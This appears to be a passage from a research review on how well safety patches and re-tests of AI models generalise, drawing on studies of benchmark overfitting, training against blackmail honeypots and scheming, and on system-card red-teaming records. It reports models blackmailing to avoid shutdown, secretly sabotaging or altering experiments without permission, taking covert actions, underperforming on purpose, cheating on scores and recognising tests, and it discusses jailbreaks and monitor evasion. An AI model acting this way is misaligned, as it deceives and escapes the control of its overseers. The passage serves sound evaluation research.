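The experiments most similar to a patching campaign concern harnesses, the software around a model, like the scaffolds in Gringras's study. Some developers now have an AI agent study failed tasks and rewrite the harness over several rounds, then report the final score on the same tasks.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this practice with three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. When they rewrote and tested the harness on the same tasks, the average success rate rose from 67.6 to 69.7 percent. They then used 45 tasks for rewriting, 10 for choosing the best version and the other 34 for a final test. The average on those 34 was 63.2 percent both before and after the rewriting. One model gained 1.2 percentage points, one stayed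 level and one lost 1.4.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of severe overfitting, but the experiment is too small to establish that. Each model attempted the 34 tasks twice, so one extra success adds about 1.5 points to its score, and chance could easily have hidden a real gain of two points.

Their comparison with plain repetition is more convincing. Running the original harness five times on each task, and keeping any answer that passed the task's own checks, raised the success rate to 82.0 percent. Counting a success in any of five attempts with the rewritten harnesses gave 79.0 percent. A developer who counted successes that way would credit the rewriting with a gain that comes from extra tries. (Rewriting did help on long video games. Claude Opus 4.8's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 43.3 to 77.5, but the agent adapted the harness to each game separately, and Wang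 and colleagues did not test whether the changes carried over to other games.)

Other harness studies suggest that gains shrink as tasks become less like those used to improve the harness. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an agent rewrote a harness using three tasks about making computer systems run faster. The gain was largest on those three tasks, persisted on other tasks of the same kind, and did not clearly extend to unrelated ones. *TransHarness* (2026) reports that gains on one benchmark can be accompanied by losses on another. A held-out test drawn from the first benchmark would not reveal those losses.

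### Why the findings differ

Allouah and Duchi's comparison best isolates the effect of the type of feedback, because it used the same routers, in the same order, and the same test questions for both types. Task scores produced more false winners on all four benchmarks. Yet Bertran and colleagues' explorers received hundreds of overall scores without noticeable overfitting. The explorers did just as well on held-out data when they learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best, which suggests they made little use of the exact numbers. This fits Blum and Hardt's suggestion that ordinary developers respond mainly to clear improvements.

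The developer's aim clearly matters, but these experiments don't show how much. When Bertran and colleagues told agents to maximise the validation score at all costs, they also let the agents read the examples. An agent with the same access but a neutral instruction might have overfitted much less, or might have trained on the examples anyway.

The reassuring results also come mostly from large test sets. The validation sets in Bertran and colleagues' classification tasks had 5,000 to 50,000 items. For a model that is right 80 percent of the time, the standard error of the score is 0.6 points on 5,000 items and 2.8 points on LiveBench's 204 reused questions. LiveBench had the largest gap under single-score feedback, even though its attackers made only a sixteenth as many submissions. However, the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

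Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) showed in *The Advantages of Multiple Classes for Reducing Overfitting from Test Set Reuse* that reusing a test set can mislead less when a classifier chooses among many categories. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, while a monitor that labels transcripts harmful or harmless has only two, so ImageNet's good record under reuse is weak evidence that a reused test of a monitor would stay reliable.

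### Where safety campaigns fall

None of these experiments measured a safety campaign, so any conclusion about campaigns is an inference from their conditions. Small test sets put campaigns at a disadvantage, since Beyer and colleagues found that common sets of harmful prompts have only 100 to 500 items. Safety claims also leave less room for error. In Bertran and colleagues' five classification tasks, validation and held-out accuracy differed by up to 1.9 percentage points even when agents received only yes-or-no feedback. An error of that size hardly matters for a classifier that is right 90 percent of the time, but it could mean that a system with a measured failure rate of 1 percent fails on 2.9 percent of attacks.

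Safety engineers also get more detailed feedback than any developer in these studies except the agents that could read the validation examples. Those agents trained on the validation examples. An engineer who adds successful attacks to a filter's training data has a better motive but is doing much the same thing.

Having many harm categories may be less of a problem than Allouah and Duchi's main theorem suggests. The theorem's worst case arises when people can combine criteria with any weights. If a developer instead sets a separate limit for each category, such as cyberattacks or self-harm, reusing the test set could mislead as much only if the number of categories approached the number of versions tested. A developer who trades one category off against another, or reports whichever average looks best, is closer to the worst case.

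Campaigns also test few versions. ChatGPT Agent went through four rounds of patching, while most of the router attacks used 32,768 submissions. In an ordinary campaign, a repair that fits the known attacks too closely is therefore probably a greater danger than scores that improve by chance.

Reused prompts may be good enough for choosing between two patches if the scores differ widely and the engineers built both patches from the same attacks. If they built only one from attacks in the test set, that patch has an unfair advantage and even the ranking is unreliable.

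## Experiments on training models against their own safety evaluations

When a safety test exposes bad behaviour, developers often train the model on examples of better behaviour and run the test again. The score usually improves. Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations have checked whether the model also behaves better outside the test. Their experiments resemble this practice more closely than the benchmark studies in the previous section do.

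### Three explanations for a better score

In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown. Suppose a developer trains one of these models on similar stories in which an AI behaves well, and blackmail falls from 20 percent of runs to 1 percent.

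The model may have become less willing to harm people to get its way in any setting, which would be a general improvement. It may instead have learned only to avoid blackmail in stories like these, a narrow fix that would leave it willing to sabotage a rival's work. Or it may have learned to recognise such stories as tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and would still blackmail someone if it believed the situation was real.

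Repeating the original test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the score would improve under all three. A developer can learn more by changing the situation, making the test look like ordinary use, or both. The table shows the results expected under each explanation, relative to those of the same model before the extra training.

| Test | General improvement | Narrow fix | Test recognition |
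|---|---|---|---|
| Similar story, obviously a test | Better | Better | Better |
| Similar story, looks like real use | Better | Better | No change |
| Different situation, obviously a test | Better | No change | Better |
| Different situation, looks like real use | Better | No change | No change |

Only a general improvement should carry over to a different situation that looks real. New scenarios alone can't show that an improvement is general, because a model that recognises the old tests may recognise the new ones too. An improvement can also have more than one cause, so the size of the change matters as well as its direction.

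### Training on scenarios like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in scenarios like the blackmail story. Anthropic used three "honeypots", which give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The unethical acts were blackmailing someone, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 percent of runs on average.

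The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the test. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Even with training examples this close to the test, the rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15 percent.

They then improved the responses by giving the model extra instructions while it generated them, such as to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The new responses more often discussed why the unethical option was wrong, whereas many of the old ones had ignored it. Training on the new responses brought the rate down to about 3 percent.

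| Training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, ordinary good responses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, responses with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on the similar scenarios did not, however, reduce misalignment in a separate automated audit, which covers a much wider range of bad behaviour. This is more consistent with a narrow fix than a general improvement. Test recognition alone doesn't seem to explain the results either, since a model that recognised the audit as a test should have scored better on it too. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

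### Improvement from less similar data

The last row of the table is for a model trained on conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. In one, a security engineer at a power company asks whether to let automated defences act without human approval, and Claude gives careful advice. The AI has no tools and faces no temptation in these conversations. Yet 3 million tokens of this data improved the honeypot score as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the honeypots, and the model also did best on an older version of the automated audit.

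The comparison varies more than how closely the training data resembles the test. Claude had rewritten every response in the advice data to fit Anthropic's "constitution", a document describing how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 1 percent to 19 percent, almost as high as with no extra training. So the quality of the responses probably explains much of the improvement, and training on scenarios similar to the test might also have worked better if the responses had been rewritten as carefully.

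The advice data was also closer to the problem than it may seem, because the researchers created it by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them and asking for relevant principles. They used the honeypots to compare many datasets, so the best one's honeypot score may be slightly inflated. The audit result is stronger evidence of a general improvement.

Other data with little resemblance to the honeypots also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent. In another, the researchers added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model never needed to ordinary chat exercises about harmful requests, and performance on the honeypots improved faster. These results support the researchers' diagnosis that the original safety training had a gap because it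 consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model could not act for itself.

Anthropic trained only two of its production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the scenarios similar to the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. These models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

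Kutasov and colleagues do think direct training is sensible for some narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. In such cases the developer needs only a narrow fix, and testing the model on new examples of the same jailbreak can show whether the fix worked. The blackmail scenario was different because the developers cared about it mainly as a sign of how models would behave in many other conflicts.

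After progress on blackmail, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for new failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) and found that newer models still fail in some scenarios. In one, a model helps run experiments at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model sabotaged it secretly, but Opus 4.5 blocked or altered it without permission and told the team in 8 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 did the same in 13.

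Opus 4.5 had scored 0 percent on the original misalignment tests, but its good behavior there evidently did not extend to every conflict between a model and the people directing it. However, Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted this scenario while testing it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that the rates are rough and don't support a ranking of models. The rates also don't show how much the newer safety training helped, because the experiment didn't include a version of Opus 4.5 without it.

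### Agents that optimise safety benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do the patching. For each of ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They devised training methods, applied them to a small open model, received its scores and tried again, producing about 150 scored methods per fault. A campaign of that length gives a method many chances to look good by luck, so the researchers separated the scores into three groups:

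1. The agents optimised three to five benchmarks for each fault. They knew the names of the benchmarks and the model's score on each, but never saw the test items.
2. A further benchmark stayed hidden from the agents. It measured the same fault with different material. The researchers used it to choose one of the leading methods for further tests.
3. In an audit with the open-source tool Petri, one AI model invented new situations and talked with the model under test, and its worst behaviour in each conversation received a score from 1 to 10. The researchers did not use these results to choose a method.

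Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to help select the method, so the method's score on it could be too good. They also checked the method that ranked first on the optimised benchmarks alone, and it beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The selected methods also did better than the untrained model in nearly all the Petri audits. These results are good evidence that the improvements extend beyond the optimised benchmarks.

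The hidden tests provide evidence about only a limited kind of generalisation. For two faults, the hidden test was a separate part of a benchmark that the agents had optimised for. The researchers also chose every hidden benchmark to involve the same underlying fault as the optimised ones. For deception, that fault was lying under pressure, so a good result wouldn't show that the model had also stopped lying when instructed to lie.

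Optimising several benchmarks at once seems to have been important. The agents' overall score was a geometric mean of the improvements, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), its best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The same method closed 2.0 percent of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9 percent).

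They found the same pattern with jailbreaks. Three teams each optimised a different benchmark and made good progress on it. But when the researchers tested each team's best method on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not optimised, the average change was close to zero. The agents had not seen any test items in these experiments, but they knew the kind of test and received scores, which let them find methods that worked for little else. Keeping test items secret is therefore not enough to prevent a narrow fix.

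Further progress on several benchmarks can also stop improving audit scores. Chen and colleagues ran the Petri audit on methods from different positions in the rankings for two faults. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 (lower is safer), the mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top method 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The mid-ranked methods achieved nearly all the improvement, but with only four methods tested per fault, the researchers can't tell whether further gains had stopped or just slowed.

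Some methods improved the safety score by making the model refuse more. In a larger experiment, agents reduced ten faults at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, and the researchers rejected any version that refused more harmless requests than before. The best acceptable version had a safety score of 21.6, but the highest-scoring rejected version reached 48.0, so a developer who looked only at the safety score would have chosen the rejected version.

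In that experiment, versions that talked more about being in a test were also rejected. But the agents were now optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The same applies to a trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, because both the search and the comparison with the released model relied on Petri. The training raised the early version's Petri score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

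Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, which is the problem of repeated testing described in an earlier section. Ten of the 39 involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these 39 attempts.

### Tests that are already public

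A model can train on a safety test without anyone intending it, because companies gather training data from the internet, where researchers publish their tests. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by experimenting on models that had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on artificial documents describing how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, even though they never mentioned a test in their reasoning. If the documents taught the models to recognise tests, a developer would not have detected this by searching their reasoning for mentions of tests.

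Publishing a test may also make scores on it worse. The Aithos Foundation, which studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, tested models on a scenario that Scheurer and colleagues published in 2024. In the scenario, a model is under pressure to make money and has a chance to use inside information about a company. The foundation wrote 200 rewordings of the prompt, 50 in each of four lengths, and ran each one 100 times on every model.

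Llama 3.3 assisted with insider trading in over 85 percent of runs with the published prompt, but in about 1 percent with shorter versions. Qwen 3 assisted in 0 percent of runs with the much shorter versions and about 30 percent with slightly shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. The foundation suggests that publishing the prompt may have created a weakness specific to its wording.

The experiment does not establish this, because it covers only one scenario. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 also did badly on rewordings of about the same length as the original, so length could matter more than publication. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the models were trained on the prompt. Its creators had added a marker to help developers keep it out of training data, and the Aithos researchers leave the cause open. A comparison with an unpublished scenario of the same length and difficulty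 would help. Even so, the result shows that relying on a single prompt can be misleading. A developer who tested Llama 3.3 only on the published version would get a very different failure rate from one who tested it on a shorter version.

### Training against scheming

A model's ability to recognise tests matters most for faults it might hide. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Scheming means pretending to share people's aims while secretly pursuing others. Training against scheming might remove it or might teach a model to conceal it better, and the two results would look the same in an ordinary test.

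The researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters for its task. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, as follows:

1. They gave the model written rules against covert actions and strategic deception, and had it work through about 950 artificial situations that tempted it to break them.
2. They kept the runs with good behaviour and good reasoning.
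3. They trained the model on these runs with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it would learn to recall and apply them.
4. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to strengthen the behaviour.

The tests consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 situations. Other researchers had built them separately, using different methods and covering different uses, so that they would differ from the training. Covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. o3 still took covert actions in five of the 26 evaluations. After further training in general abilities, a trained model's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3 to 0.8 percent.

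The independent tests make a purely narrow fix unlikely, but the models had also become more likely to remark that they might be in a test. The share of runs with such remarks rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 percent for o4-mini. Recognising a test made the models behave better. When the researchers edited the models' written reasoning, removing remarks about tests raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and adding them lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent.

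Judging by the models' written reasoning, greater awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. For o3, the share of runs in which the reasoning mentioned being tested rose by 2.2 percentage points after training, while covert actions fell by 12.6 points. Even if each additional mention had prevented one covert action, the increase would account for less than a fifth of the fall. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives slightly over half (4.6 of 8.4 points). In the experiments that edited the reasoning, covert actions were only 24 to 45 percent less common with these mentions than without them, whereas training reduced covert actions thirtyfold. These comparisons miss any awareness that the models did not write down.

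One of OpenAI's tests looked more like real use. It used conversations representative of ordinary traffic, including some in which a model might falsely claim to have finished a task. The training reduced deception in this test from 31.4 percent to 14.2 percent. This supports a general improvement, because both the situations and the type of deception differ from those in training. But the reduction was roughly twofold, compared with thirtyfold on the scheming tests. OpenAI cautions that the two tests use different methods and says it does not fully understand the gap. The model may have recognized the scheming tests as tests and behaved better in them, or the training may have addressed everyday false claims less well than scheming.

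### How awareness changes without a patch

Evaluation awareness can also rise without any safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which draws on Apollo's tests, follows o3 through part of its capabilities training, which came before its safety training and included no safety tasks. Over this period, the share of safety test runs in which o3 showed awareness of the test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. A developer who compares versions from before and after such training may therefore see the safety score change because the model recognizes the test, even if the mitigation is the same.

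The study uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how its work will be graded or monitored. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, such reasoning fell from 54.9 percent of runs at a late stage of capability training to 2.7 percent in the released o3, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or not to write down its thoughts about grading. The researchers are working on ways to distinguish the two.

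Awareness and misbehaviour can also rise together. In another test, the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will stop its release, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. Between the same two stages of training, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent of runs, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

A fall in how often a model mentions being tested is just as hard to interpret. According to Forkast, a technology news site, Apollo found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a safety test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might recognise tests less often or only say so less often.

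### How much recognition changes behaviour

Experiments on other models have found effects of different sizes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports Aranguri and Bloom's finding that remarks about testing made Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, refuse more often on one safety benchmark. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

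The type of remark may explain some of the disagreement. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared runs that kept a sentence about being tested with runs that cut it out, looking only at those in which the model did not return to the subject. Keeping a sentence that described the prompt as a safety test raised refusals by 3.9 percentage points. Keeping one that described it as a test of abilities made no clear difference. (Selecting runs by what the model wrote later could bias this comparison, because the sentence itself may affect whether the subject comes up again.)

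Simple comparisons between runs in which a model suspects a test and runs in which it doesn't can give larger differences. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous runs in which it seemed to suspect a test, and in 39 percent of the others. Awareness may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks that looked most like tests may also have been the easiest to recognise as dangerous. In one run, a model suspected a test and considered that refusing might be the right answer, but it guessed that the evaluators probably wanted the task done and did it.

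Evaluation awareness is hard to measure. When asked, models can tell test transcripts from real ones well above chance, but that doesn't show that they noticed they were being tested during the test itself. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. It recommends rewriting test prompts to look like real use, including control changes that should have no effect, and reporting which kind of awareness a study measured.

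The most useful way to evaluate a patched model would be to run the old and new versions on both the original tests and realistic rewrites of them. If misbehaviour fell from 20 to 1 percent on the originals but only from 25 to 20 percent on the rewrites, most of the improvement would depend on cues that the rewriting removed. If it fell from 25 to 2 percent on the rewrites, test recognition would be a poor explanation for the improvement, unless the model could still recognise the rewrites as tests. The fix might still work only in situations like those tested, which the developer could check by repeating the comparison in different ones.

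Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 covers three families of scenarios designed to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. In all three, the model often said it might be in a test, and Anthropic suspected that it recognised many of the other runs as tests without saying so. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real situation, and decided not to publish them in full.

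Anthropic still ran the scenarios because a bad result would have been worrying. Haiku 4.5 behaved well in almost every run, with a few exceptions that may have come from misunderstanding the scenario. In Anthropic's broader automated audit, 9 percent of transcripts contained clear signs that the model was aware of being tested, even after the company had filtered the scenarios for realism. Anthropic reported the audit results but said this awareness reduced its trust in them.

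The card gave evaluation awareness as the reason for withholding the scenario results. Seven months later, Kutasov and colleagues reported that Haiku 4.5 had also been trained on scenarios similar to the honeypots, so its good behaviour could also have come from a narrow fix.

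## Published records of patching during red-teaming

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card describing each major model and its safety tests. Some of these cards, along with a few other company reports, show what a developer patched during red-teaming and what it then offered as evidence of safety. Like medical case reports on single patients, these records can establish that something happened, but they have no comparison group and can't show how common it is. The companies also choose what to publish, and they leave out details that would help attackers.

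Most of these campaigns looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests without being redesigned for each one. Developers worry most about these jailbreaks because they expect a novice trying to make a biological weapon would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months.

### ChatGPT Agent

When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as if it had that capability. The case for release therefore depended on the safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether an answer is safe to show. OpenAI also bans users who seek dangerous material.

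According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, first attacked o3, an older model protected by an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of testing and patching, it found seven universal attacks, all of which later worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to send the institute the updated system for further testing. The institute's published results therefore covered earlier versions, and they contributed only a list of since-patched attacks to the case for the released one. The card does not give the number of attempts behind the seven attacks, which is needed to estimate how many similar attacks remained.

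In another campaign, 16 red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety attacked a pre-release version with early versions of the monitor. They sent OpenAI 179 submissions, of which they considered 110 unsafe and 69 safe but worth a second look. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before release, OpenAI patched the weakness behind each of these submissions or decided after manual review that its policy allowed the content.

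The testers submitted only conversations they thought worth reporting, so 16 out of 179 is not an attack success rate. OpenAI also doesn't say how many of the 16 it patched and how many it cleared, so readers can't tell whether they were mostly real weaknesses or mostly scoring errors. Clearing a submission can be reasonable, but it changes the score after reviewers know the result. A fair review would also recheck some submissions below the thresholds, to catch any that were scored too low.

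OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on a deliberately difficult set of examples. Some were successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and others were borderline cases. The monitor caught 84 percent of the dangerous examples, and 65 percent of the examples it flagged were dangerous. The earlier version would have scored zero on the jailbreaks it had missed, so almost any change would look like progress on that part of the set. The 84 percent could underestimate the new monitor's performance in use, because the examples are unusually hard, or overestimate it, if engineers had studied the same misses while improving the monitor.

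The system also seems to have changed while outsiders were measuring its abilities. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was giving ChatGPT Agent questions from two private biology tests when the product stopped searching and reasoning at length. It began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. SecureBio noticed the change and OpenAI reported it, so readers know to disregard those scores. A smaller change might have gone unnoticed and made the model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it was.

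One study in the card came closer to a confirmatory test. People without a biology background took quizzes about making biological weapons, with and without ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had decided beforehand to count a difference of 0.6 standard deviations as a large effect, and tested whether the model raised scores by more than that. The *p*-values were 0.95 and 0.99, so testing whether the effect was smaller than 0.6 would give roughly 0.05 and 0.01. This is decent evidence against a large effect on quiz scores, though again for a pre-release version.

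Testing continued after the release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them, then built an attack that worked about half the time and could have let someone impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The flaws were unrelated to biology, so they don't contradict the earlier results, but they show how much a long campaign can miss outside its focus.

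### GPT-5

The UK institute worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. It submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by fixing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining its classifiers. OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring against a set of universal jailbreaks the institute had found, and measured the improvement on the same set. As with the retest of the 299 prompts in the first section, this does not show how well the repairs work against other attacks.

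The institute kept attacking the system after each change, and this provides better evidence than the replay. In its view, as OpenAI reports it, the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of warnings along the way, so a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the institute, so this last step is an inference. (During the ChatGPT Agent campaign, OpenAI had sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, and its staff banned every active tester. Someone who spreads the work over many accounts might be harder to catch.)

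The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of request. It also says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. The 40-fold figure comes from a fresh search against each model, which makes it more informative than rerunning old attacks, but the two models will have differed in more than their patches.

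GPT-5's system card mixes evidence from several versions. Because GPT-5 used the same monitoring models as ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI reprinted the 84 percent figure instead of testing the monitor again. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give safe, general answers to some requests that older models would have refused outright, and a monitor may make different errors on such answers.

OpenAI also reused the difficult prompts from the ChatGPT Agent campaign. ChatGPT Agent had responded safely to 87.9 percent of them, and GPT-5's main reasoning model responded safely to 92.1 percent. The gain might be smaller on new prompts if the old ones, or lessons from them, influenced GPT-5's training.

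Several teams then attacked GPT-5. In one campaign, 19 biologists spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks, three of which produced specific information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing a weapon. The biologists worked with a prototype of the monitor switched on, and OpenAI concluded that the monitor would have blocked all three. On a public red-teaming platform run by the company Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good jailbreak reports (0.98 percent). OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups of similar attacks and examined ten from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were harmless answers wrongly graded as dangerous.

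The 58 attacks fall into six groups of related attacks, so they provide much less evidence about the monitor's miss rate than 58 independent draws from everything attackers might try. Independent draws would put the miss rate below about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. The phrase "would have blocked" also suggests that OpenAI ran existing attacks past the monitor, in which case the attackers could not adapt to its decisions.

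One of the UK institute's jailbreaks got past every layer of GPT-5's defences, and OpenAI was still patching it when the system card came out. The record therefore shows that experts with inside information could break the safeguards, with considerable effort and many warnings. The card does not include results for the patch.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which it applies to models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, themselves language models, that scan the main model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is unusually clear about which version of the safeguards each result applies to.

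| Test | Classifiers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons | Earlier version | 339 people got past the first question and four answered all eight |
| Red-teaming by 405 invited testers | Earlier version | No universal jailbreak with near-complete answers in over 3,000 hours |
| 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions | Release candidate | 99.7% blocked |
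| Old attacks from outside testers | Earlier version and release candidate | 93.1% and 98.3% blocked |

The strongest evidence from human attackers comes from versions of the system that Anthropic did not release. The four people who completed the public challenge needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. Anthropic warns that the production system might be less robust than these results imply, because its classifiers are smaller and are designed to block fewer harmless requests.

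To connect the old results to the new system, Anthropic tested the release candidate and the earlier system, which had withstood the 3,000 hours of red-teaming, on the same attacks. Outside testers had devised these attacks against an early version of the classifiers, and Anthropic kept the ones that drew out at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The earlier system blocked 93.1 percent of them and the release candidate blocked 98.3 percent, so the release candidate missed about a quarter as many. The implied argument is that because the earlier system was hard to break and the release candidate does better on the same attacks, the release candidate is probably at least as hard to break.

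This argument is somewhat persuasive, and much better than citing the old results as if they applied to the new system. But it has the same weakness as any replay, because the testers aimed their attacks at an early version. The comparison is more informative if Anthropic kept these attacks, and close variations of them, out of the release candidate's training data. Smaller classifiers that block less would normally miss more attacks, so the higher score means either that Anthropic's training methods had improved or that the new classifiers fitted the old attacks unusually well. Finding out which would require skilled people to search for new attacks.

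The 99.7 percent figure is also limited because all ten thousand prompts derive from 25 questions, and because Anthropic took the answers in these robustness tests from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model.

People also attacked pre-release versions through a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses) and other red-teaming. They found several jailbreaks that worked, though most produced poor or incomplete answers, and Anthropic had a remedy for each. The report gives counts of testers and hours for the earlier versions but not for these. Anthropic set no numerical target for robustness because it considered the risk impossible to quantify with any confidence. Instead, it assessed whether the safeguards put "significant obstacles" in the way of the most likely routes to harm. The published evidence supports that claim reasonably well, partly because the claim does not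 require much precision.

The report also contains an experiment on patching. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming and split them by date. A language model wrote variations on the attacks in the first half, and Anthropic trained a classifier on the variations. On the second half, the attack success rate fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to make and an hour or two to evaluate. But the false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

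Because the test attacks came later than the training attacks, this result is better evidence about new cases than a replay would be. The test resembles what happens after a release, when a developer patches known attacks and then faces new ones. But the people who wrote the later attacks were still facing the old classifier. If Anthropic had installed the new one halfway through, the attackers would have seen their methods fail and tried something else.

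### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, gives the clearest example of an untested final version. The UK institute took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

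Other outside teams had also attacked GPT-5.5, and the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks from their campaigns that OpenAI had verified. That test replayed known attacks, whereas the earlier version had failed against a new one. The results therefore don't show whether the institute would have needed six hours or much longer to break the launch version.

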